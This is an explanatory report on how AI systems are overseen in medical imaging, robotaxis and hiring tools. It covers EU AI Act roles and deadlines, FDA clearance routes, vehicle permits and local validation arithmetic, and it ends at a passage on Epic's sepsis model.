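# Who oversees AI in healthcare, autonomous driving and hiring

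## The parties, the three settings and what oversight means

Overseeing an AI system means deliberately monitoring it, with the power to intervene, to reduce harm from its use. In healthcare, driving and hiring, several parties share this work. The company that builds a system tests it before sale, and the organisation that buys it checks whether it works on site. Staff review its outputs. Public authorities set rules and investigate failures, and the people affected complain or sue. The division of work differs greatly between the three fields, partly because each inherited its rules from older law on medical devices, motor vehicles or employment discrimination. In the European Union, a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, adds to those older laws, though its main duties for such systems do not apply yet.

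### Three systems

A hospital may run software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a typical version. It takes in the images, the scanner settings and sometimes a few clinical details, and produces a flag such as "suspected ICH" (intracranial haemorrhage), a probability score, a marked-up image and a draft report. A radiologist reads the scan, accepts or overrides the software's finding, and signs the report, within minutes in an emergency. The software also moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue before anyone has looked at them, so a scan with a bleed that the software misses keeps its ordinary place.

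A robotaxi uses a detailed map and data from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It issues steering, braking and acceleration commands many times a second and carries them out without human approval. A remote employee can advise a stuck car, which is known as remote assistance, but the car still drives itself, and a collision can unfold faster than the employee could make sense of the scene.

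The engineering body SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5, and a car's level determines whether a human or the system is driving. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road constantly and is still the driver. At level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city in reasonable weather, and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are level 4. A level 4 car being tested may still carry a safety driver to supervise the system, even though it is designed to work without one.

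An employer's ranking tool scores or ranks applicants using their CVs, application forms or recorded interviews. A recruiter then decides whom to invite, usually over days or weeks. Each applicant still gets little attention, since employers turn to these tools when they have more applications than they have time to read. The recruiter may never read applications near the bottom of the list. The tool's errors are hard to notice because the employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

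### The five parties

The developer is the company that builds the system and puts it on the market. The AI Act calls it the provider. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also covers a firm that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name.

The operator is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the hospital, the robotaxi company or the employer. The Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps these six categories and how a company can move between them.

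The front-line overseer is the person who reviews single outputs or watches the system as it runs, such as a radiologist, recruiter, safety driver or remote assistant. The affected person is someone the system's decisions act on. Some affected people chose to use the system, as a robotaxi passenger does, but usually they did not, like a pedestrian at a crossing. Neither role is among the about seventy terms Article 3 now defines, although later articles give overseers tasks and affected people some rights.

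The regulator is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration covers scan software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers vehicles, alongside state agencies that issue permits for driverless cars. Hiring tools have no comparable product regulator in the United States. Agencies that enforce discrimination law can act on how an employer uses a tool, but do not vet the tools themselves. Under the AI Act, each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale.

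One company can be both developer and operator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, develops a driving system and runs a ride service with it. A hospital that trains and uses its own scan model also holds both roles. The advantage is that the people who see the failures work for the organisation that can rewrite the software. But there is no separate customer to check the product before it is used, as there is when a hospital buys from a vendor. Such a hospital has its own reasons to test the product and can refuse to pay for it.

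### When an operator becomes the developer in law

Roles can also change after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the AI Act's current rule for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026. High-risk systems are those under the Act's strictest duties for permitted uses. An operator takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

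Before selling an AI system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that retrains a bought-in scan tool on its own patients' data could well be making a substantial modification, unless the developer had planned for such retraining from the outset. Smaller adjustments are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about which changes count as substantial.

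An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants has arguably given it a new, high-risk purpose and so become the provider. The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must normally give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which a chatbot company can do in its terms of use. An employer that goes ahead anyway must meet a provider's duties without much of what the developer knows about the system.

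### When the EU duties start

None of the high-risk duties binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, pushed the dates back:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as its example.
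- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, listed in Annex I. The National Law Review names medical devices among them, so this is the date for scan software that needs outside certification.

Robotaxis fall largely outside this timetable. Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, and the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes the rules for approving vehicles.

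A system already on the market before the duties begin to apply to it also stays outside them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that began using a ranking tool in November 2027 could in principle keep using it for years without the duties applying.

Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are legally presumed to comply, so they have good reason to wait for one. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

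Until the high-risk rules take effect, the Act requires rather little of operators in these settings. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A ban on emotion recognition in workplaces has applied since February 2025.

### What counts as oversight

The word "oversight" can mean anything from a glance at a screen to a national inspectorate, so it needs a definition. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This definition came out of a seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025, which *Challenges of Human Oversight*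 (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

The word "deliberate" excludes errors caught by chance. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but a hospital cannot count on it. Oversight in this sense begins when the hospital gives someone the task, the training and the time to check results. Even then, signing off on every output is not enough if the errors still get through.

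Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, as a safety driver does. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, as a radiologist does. In synergy, a person corrects the system where it is wrong and leaves it alone where it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Research on human reviewers gives mixed support even for error detection, though people who buy AI tools often seem to assume synergy.

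Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an individual overseer to be effective. The person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. They illustrate the third condition with a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the condition is not met, however willing the person is.

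The two papers differ on how far oversight extends, even though they share two authors. Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring a system's overall performance and making engineering decisions as separate tasks that an overseer may also have. Gaube and colleagues include much of that work in oversight. Their wider definition fits these three settings better because some failures do not show up in single cases. For example, a recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot see that a tool gives lower scores to a whole group. But when more people count as overseers, each of them can more easily assume that another one is watching.

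### The loop and its three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene. The intervention produces new information, and the loop starts again.

With the CT software, a radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the patient is in danger, decides to override the finding and corrects the report. In a second, slower loop, a clinical safety officer collects such cases and sees that the misses cluster, for example in patients who have recently had surgery. A hospital committee then restricts the tool to other patients, and the clinical lead informs the vendor.

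Either loop can break at several points. The overseer may not receive the relevant information, may not notice it, or may misread it. An overseer who reads it correctly may lack the authority or skill to act, and sometimes no workable action exists. Time is the usual obstacle in driving. A remote employee cannot use a warning that arrives half a second before an impact, so most of the human work that could prevent a crash has to happen before the car sets out or after earlier near-misses.

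The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases and changing the system or how people use it, for example by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Front-line overseers work in the real-time layer. Developers are mainly in the systemic layer, where they share the work with the operator's senior staff, such as the head of radiology. Regulators are in the compliance layer, along with the operator's compliance officers, so the operator has people in all three layers. One person can also fill more than one role. For example, a radiologist oversees the tool while using it, and may report a pattern of errors to those in the systemic layer.

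Affected people have no layer of their own in the framework. They are part of the task that others oversee, and a source of signals such as patient reports and negligence claims. This usually matches practice. A patient or a rejected applicant may have the best evidence that something went wrong, but can rarely make anyone stop the system.

### The hiring exercise and the problem of many hands

To try out the framework, its authors turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnostic imaging. The hiring case concerns a system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent, using a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

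A hiring manager checks the audio and transcript quality for each applicant and may ignore the score. A technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the ratings of different groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them concern fairness. Writing down these roles revealed that responsibility could become diffused between two formally designated overseers, and Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and better ways to hold people accountable.

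They do not name the pair, but the obvious candidate in the completed template is the technician and the compliance officers. Both are allowed to stop the scoring system and to use their own discretion about when, so each might wait for the other. Some of the framework's own authors filled in the template for an illustrative system, so it doesn't show how often real employers have this problem. It does suggest that appointing a second overseer can weaken oversight if nobody settles who acts first.

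When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. Suppose that the interview tool rejects good candidates because of their accents. One firm supplied software that transcribes accented speech poorly. The developer built a scoring model on top of it, the employer chose the cut-off score, and the manager followed the scores because there were only two days to review 400 videos. Each can blame somebody else with some justification.

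Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. The manager in this example had the power to ignore a score but no figures on how the tool treated different groups, so it makes little sense to blame the manager for a pattern that only those figures would reveal. In practice, people may do so anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

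### Who carries each stage

One practical response is to divide oversight into stages and identify who carries out most of each one. The table does this roughly, and is closer to American practice than to European. For liability, it lists the party most likely to have to pay.

| Stage | Scan software | Robotaxi | Ranking tool for job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Regulator, on the developer's evidence | Developer, with state permits in places such as California | Operator (the employer) |
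| Local checks | Operator (the hospital) | Robotaxi company, as developer and operator | Operator, often with the developer's figures |
| Human review | Radiologist | Safety driver or remote assistant | Recruiter |
| Incident reporting | Developer, with reports from hospitals | Robotaxi company | No settled party |
| Audit | Regulator or, in Europe, a certification body | Robotaxi company, through reviewers it hires | Auditor that the employer hires, where the law requires one |
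| Contestation | Patient | Injured road user | Applicant |
| Liability | Hospital and clinician | Robotaxi company | Employer |

In the driving column, the same company appears at nearly every stage, so it is usually clear whom to approach, but that company also supplies much of the safety evidence. The work on scan software is spread across more parties, and a hospital and a vendor can each believe that the other is tracking the tool's accuracy. Hiring involves the fewest outside parties, starting at the approval stage. An American employer can usually start using AI to rank applicants without outside approval, while a regulator has to clear most scan software before a hospital can buy it.

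## Who decides that a system may be used

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether AI software that reads medical scans is ready for use. Robotaxi companies largely make that decision for themselves, as do employers that use AI to rank applicants. The evidence behind these decisions also varies widely.

### Clearance by comparison

The FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device, and a device can reach the American market by three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the developer to supply evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, which also creates a category for later products of the same kind. Most developers instead file a 510(k) submission, in which they must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to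 a predicate, a comparable device already legally on sale.

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) came through 510(k) and only 21 through premarket approval.

Suppose a company builds software that flags suspected brain bleeds. The company picks an earlier bleed detector as the predicate, shows that both have the same intended use, and argues that its different algorithm raises no new kind of safety question. The performance evidence is typically a test on stored scans that radiologists have already checked for bleeds. If FDA reviewers accept the file, the company may sell the software for the stated purpose, such as moving suspected bleeds up a radiologist's queue. Clearance does not mean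 that patients do better in hospitals that use the software.

One careful examination can support many later products. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k). This saves repeated work, but a weakness in the early evidence can carry over to later devices.

There is little direct evidence of how these systems perform in use. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review, covered 717 radiology devices with submission documents. Developers had tested 5 per cent of them prospectively, on new cases as they arose, and 8 per cent with a person using the software. The lack of testing with people is the bigger problem, because a tool that is accurate by itself may not make a radiologist more accurate.

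Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. They found 34 trials, 30 of them prospective. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The title somewhat overstates the problem. The search relied on links in the FDA's summary pages, so it could have missed trials that hospitals ran after clearance. Also, about a quarter of the authorisations in Alshahrani's count are for scanners and other imaging machines that contain AI, and their effect on deaths would be hard to isolate. But even if the search missed nine in ten of the outcome trials, about 98 per cent of the devices would still have no such trial.

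### Changes agreed in advance

A clearance covers the device as the developer described it, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This is inconvenient for software that improves with retraining, but developers can avoid repeated submissions by including a predetermined change control plan in the original one. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the developer can later release changes that fit it without a new submission.

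The bleed detector's developer might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it misses no more bleeds than before on a fixed test set. Teaching it to find tumours would be a new use, so it would fall outside the plan. The FDA approves the procedure and the pass mark in advance, but the developer runs the test and judges the result.

The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

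### When the clinician takes the regulator's place

Some medical software needs no clearance at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
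- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that detects bleeding by analyzing medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so it remains under FDA oversight. Software that takes a recorded diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat and lists treatments in order of priority can qualify.

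The condition about independent review moves oversight from the regulator to the clinician. The reasoning is that a doctor who can see why the software suggests a treatment can catch a bad suggestion, so the FDA need not examine the product first. A doctor may catch some errors this way, such as a suggestion that ignores an allergy. But nobody can tell from one patient whether a tool is wrong for one patient in fifty or one in five. A premarket test could measure the error rate, but an exempt product can go on sale without any outside body having seen such a test. The developer also decides initially whether its own product is exempt.

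The FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The current version of its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the 6 January version with its 2022 predecessor. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it produced a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA still does not say that such products meet the legal conditions for not being a device, but it has chosen not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For developers, the practical result is the same as if the products met all the conditions, except that the FDA can reverse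 this policy without Congress.

Whether the FDA regulates a tool can depend on small differences in what the tool does. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, the FDA will not regulate a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A tool may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, but it is a device if it also analyses the image. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where between 24 hours and the distant future its oversight begins. They also note that the FDA sought no public comment on the January changes, and worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

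The exemption excludes urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and considers this bias worse under time pressure. The limit is sensible, but a family doctor with a full waiting room may not have much time to review the advice either.

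Generative AI makes independent review harder still. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that large language models cannot satisfy the condition. A model's explanation of its advice is itself generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that advice. The model may also cite a real study that does not support the claim. The article's conclusion seems too sweeping, because a doctor who can trace a recommendation to a current guideline and to facts in the patient's record can review a basis for it, however the model reached it. But the doctor has to open the guideline to do this, and the software is appealing because it saves doctors that work.

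Older tools raise the same problem. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* discusses NarxCare, which gives clinicians a proprietary score for a patient's opioid risk. The tool has bypassed premarket review, even though its users may be unable to check the basis of a score. Reports are mounting that patients have been refused pain treatment because of their scores.

### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

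Unlike a bleed detector, which takes in a scan and returns a flag, a medical chatbot may take in almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next time. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for comments on how to handle products like the chatbot. The paper changes no policy, and the FDA did not address whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

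The proposed risk scheme rates software by what it does and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software may give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software does not act itself. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

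The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, explains that an instruction may still count as one even if it adds "talk to your doctor". A conversation can also drift from general facts to instructions over several turns. Sending too many people to hospital also counts as a failure. Covington notes that the FDA has not matched the scheme to the three existing device classes or said which generative functions count as devices. A developer could therefore place its product on both axes and still not know whether it needs clearance.

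The FDA is considering an approach to evidence that is closer to how doctors qualify. The developer would run the finished product through standard tests of clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and reliability, including whether it recognises an emergency and whether users can talk it into exceeding its role. Testing only the underlying general-purpose model would not be enough. The developer would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example by replaying old cases, hiring actors to play patients, or running the software on live cases with its output hidden from staff (shadow deployment). Riskier products might need a prospective study.

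How well a medical AI device must perform before it may be used is still an open question. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a device could outperform the median clinician and still make errors that a good panel would catch.

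The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed for this trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. Change plans are also difficult for a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model, because it cannot easily specify changes that the model's owner has yet to decide on. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the owner would tell the agency about the model's training data, known failures and update commitments. The device company would still have to show that its own product is safe.

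The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### Vehicles: the maker certifies, the state permits

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale, but it can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

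None of those standards measures how well an automated system drives, so a company can install its system in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and meet the federal standards without first proving to NHTSA that the system can handle a busy junction. A vehicle designed without those controls may need an exemption from particular standards, and the company then has to make a safety case for departing from them. An exemption ordinarily covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

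States fill part of the gap through their power over who may drive on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. To test without a driver, the company has to define where and in what conditions its cars will operate, keep a communication link to remote staff, carry insurance and give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. It also has to certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe. Officials review the application and can restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, but they do not give the cars a driving test.

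California can also take the permit away. In October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Other states require less. Texas long required no permit, and the authorisation scheme it enacted in 2025 relies largely on the company's own statements.

Members of Congress have tried since 2017 to pass a federal law on automated driving. A House subcommittee advanced a recent attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, in February. The bill would require the developer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It would also raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. Requiring a safety case would give federal officials more evidence to examine, but it is not the same as requiring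 their approval before a car goes on the road.

### Britain's named company and the UN's safety case

The United Kingdom requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they are used as such. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without a human watching it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to meet its obligations for as long as the vehicle is in use.

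The Act distinguishes two other roles. A "user-in-charge" sits in the vehicle, ready to take over when prompted, and generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. If a vehicle can complete a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The same company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity.

Ministers must also publish safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime. The government plans to start the main scheme in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that small passenger services could start from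 spring 2026 under a separate permit.

International rules are moving in a similar direction. WP.29, a United Nations forum, writes vehicle regulations that many countries, including the UK and the EU members, use for type approval. Under type approval, an authority must approve a design before companies sell it. WP.29's Regulation 157 has covered automated lane-keeping on motorways since 2021. In January 2026 one of the forum's working parties endorsed a much broader draft on automated driving, and WP.29 plans to vote on it in June. Regulations enter into force at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so even if WP.29 adopts the draft in June, it would not bind anyone before about January 2027.

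Under the draft, the developer has to present a safety case and show that it manages safety properly across the whole organisation. Assessors examine both, check the claims with track and road tests, and expect the company to monitor its vehicles in service. This addresses a weakness of fixed tests, since a developer can tune a system to pass twenty known manoeuvres. However, the approach depends heavily on whether the assessors can find flaws in an argument that the developer has spent years constructing. The United States belongs to a parallel UN agreement that does not require government type approval, so adopting the rules would not by itself end self-certification there.

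### Hiring tools: the developer assesses itself

An American employer can start using a ranking tool without showing anyone how accurate it is. Discrimination law applies from the first day, but it is usually enforced through complaints. If applicants show that a tool disproportionately screens out a protected group, the employer may have to prove that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. New York City is a partial exception because it requires an independent bias audit before use, though no official has to approve the tool.

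From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers of hiring tools to assess their own products before sale, in a procedure called internal control. The developer checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it built the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An authority can demand the file later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the sale.

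A developer may also conclude that a tool on the Act's list is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it excludes most software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must certify any product in Class IIa or above. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, and the developer pays its fees. It examines the quality system, the technical file and the clinical evidence. The AI Act's requirements for such devices are due to become part of the same assessment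 when they take effect in August 2028.

In Europe, the developer makes the initial classification, based on a statement of intended purpose that it also writes. Software that recommends an antibiotic to a doctor may need no FDA review in the United States but still need a notified body's certificate in Europe. Notified bodies do not examine European hiring tools, although a low score can keep someone from getting a job.

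### The evidence each route demands

| Route | Main evidence before use | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an earlier device, usually with tests on stored cases | FDA |
| US decision-support exemption | None that an outsider must see | Developer, then the clinician case by case |
| EU medical device, Class IIa and above | Technical file, clinical evidence and quality system | Notified body |
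| US federal vehicle rules | Maker's certification against standards that do not test automated driving | Maker |
| California driverless permit | Operating limits, safety plans and the company's own certification | State officials |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (planned for 2027) | Evidence of safe and legal driving, and a fit company to answer for it | Government |
| EU hiring tool (from December 2027) | Technical file and quality system | Developer |
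| US hiring tool | Generally none | Employer, if it chooses |

These approval routes are hard to rank by strictness. The FDA can refuse a device but often bases its decision on stored cases. A robotaxi company in California may have driven millions of test miles, but officials know about them mainly from the company's own reports. Few of these routes require both an independent examiner and realistic evidence, though both are useful.

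### How strict should prior approval be?

The main argument for strict approval is that developers may never produce evidence that regulators don't require before sale. A developer who needs approval has a reason to pay for a good study, and that reason largely disappears once the product is on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI companies reward clearance much more than evidence of clinical benefit, and that reimbursement policies cover cleared devices whether or not patients do better.

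Approval also protects people who cannot check a system themselves, such as a pedestrian who has no chance to inspect a robotaxi's safety record before crossing the road. This argument is especially strong for hiring, where mistakes are harder to notice. A crash is visible and leads to an investigation, but an applicant whom a tool wrongly ranked 300th usually hears nothing more. Relying on later correction is therefore risky in hiring, yet hiring tools face the least scrutiny before use.

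Opponents' first objection is delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports two risk axes but warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include the companies that would bear the cost, but a year's delay to a good bleed detector also harms people. Alshahrani counted 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025, so FDA clearance has hardly stopped the market from growing. However, that growth came under a route that rarely demands prospective studies, so it is weak evidence of what a stricter one would do.

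The more serious objection is that tests before approval do not predict performance in use. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA itself has said retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions. According to RAPS, Patel and Blumenthal consider it infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction with a generative tool in advance. They propose overseeing such tools for as long as they are in use, much as society oversees doctors.

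Fatal crashes are rare enough that it takes a great deal of driving to show statistically that a self-driving system is safer than human drivers. Roughly 1.2 people die in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its system has a lower death rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, the distance at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. A regulator cannot reasonably require that before the first public ride, and after a major software update it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

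This is a good argument against treating approval as final, but a weaker one for abolishing it. Shadow deployment tests a medical tool on live patients without exposing them to its errors, and a safety driver allows similar testing of a robotaxi, though with more risk. Approval in stages could use these tests, with wider permission as the evidence grows, but it only works if someone is prepared to refuse the next stage. California's permits already allow staged approval to some extent.

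An employer could also run a ranking tool for a few months without showing recruiters its rankings. The employer would then see which applicants the tool would have rejected, and whether the ones recruiters hired turned out to be good at the job. It would not learn how applicants rejected by both would have performed.

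## What hospitals, fleet operators and employers must check

An operator that has bought or built a permitted system must still check whether the system works on its own patients, roads or applicants. The developer usually provides instructions, a statement of the system's limits and some test results. The operator must then train staff, test the system on its own cases (local validation), keep monitoring it, and give someone the authority to switch it off. A robotaxi company can do nearly all of this in-house. A hospital depends partly on what its vendor discloses, and an employer often knows even less about the tool it has bought.

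### Why the developer's test does not settle local performance

Developers of diagnostic software usually report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. Suppose a developer reports a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. A doctor looking at a flag needs a third figure, the chance that this patient really has the disease, and that depends on how common the disease is among the hospital's patients. If *p* is the share of patients who have it:

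chance that a flag is right = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags. For 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, the formula gives:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 47% | 14% |

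The software performs identically at both hospitals, but staff at Hospital B see about six false alarms for every correct flag and may well start to ignore the alerts. Hospital B could have predicted this ratio with simple arithmetic if it knew its own disease rate.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change from place to place. A hospital may use a different scanner, or see more small bleeds, which are harder to spot than large ones. If specificity at Hospital B were 85 per cent, false alarms would rise to 147 and only about one flag in ten would be right. A hospital can measure its own rates only by running the software on its own cases.

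Measuring the software's sensitivity precisely takes many confirmed cases. A thousand scans at Hospital B contain about 20 patients with the disease. If the software finds 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. Narrowing the interval to five points either way requires about 250 patients with the disease, or roughly 12,500 consecutive scans. The hospital can save work by pulling confirmed cases from its archive, but a small hospital may need years to accumulate 250 of them.

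### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a gap between a developer's figures and a hospital's own involves Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had a model in Epic's software that scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

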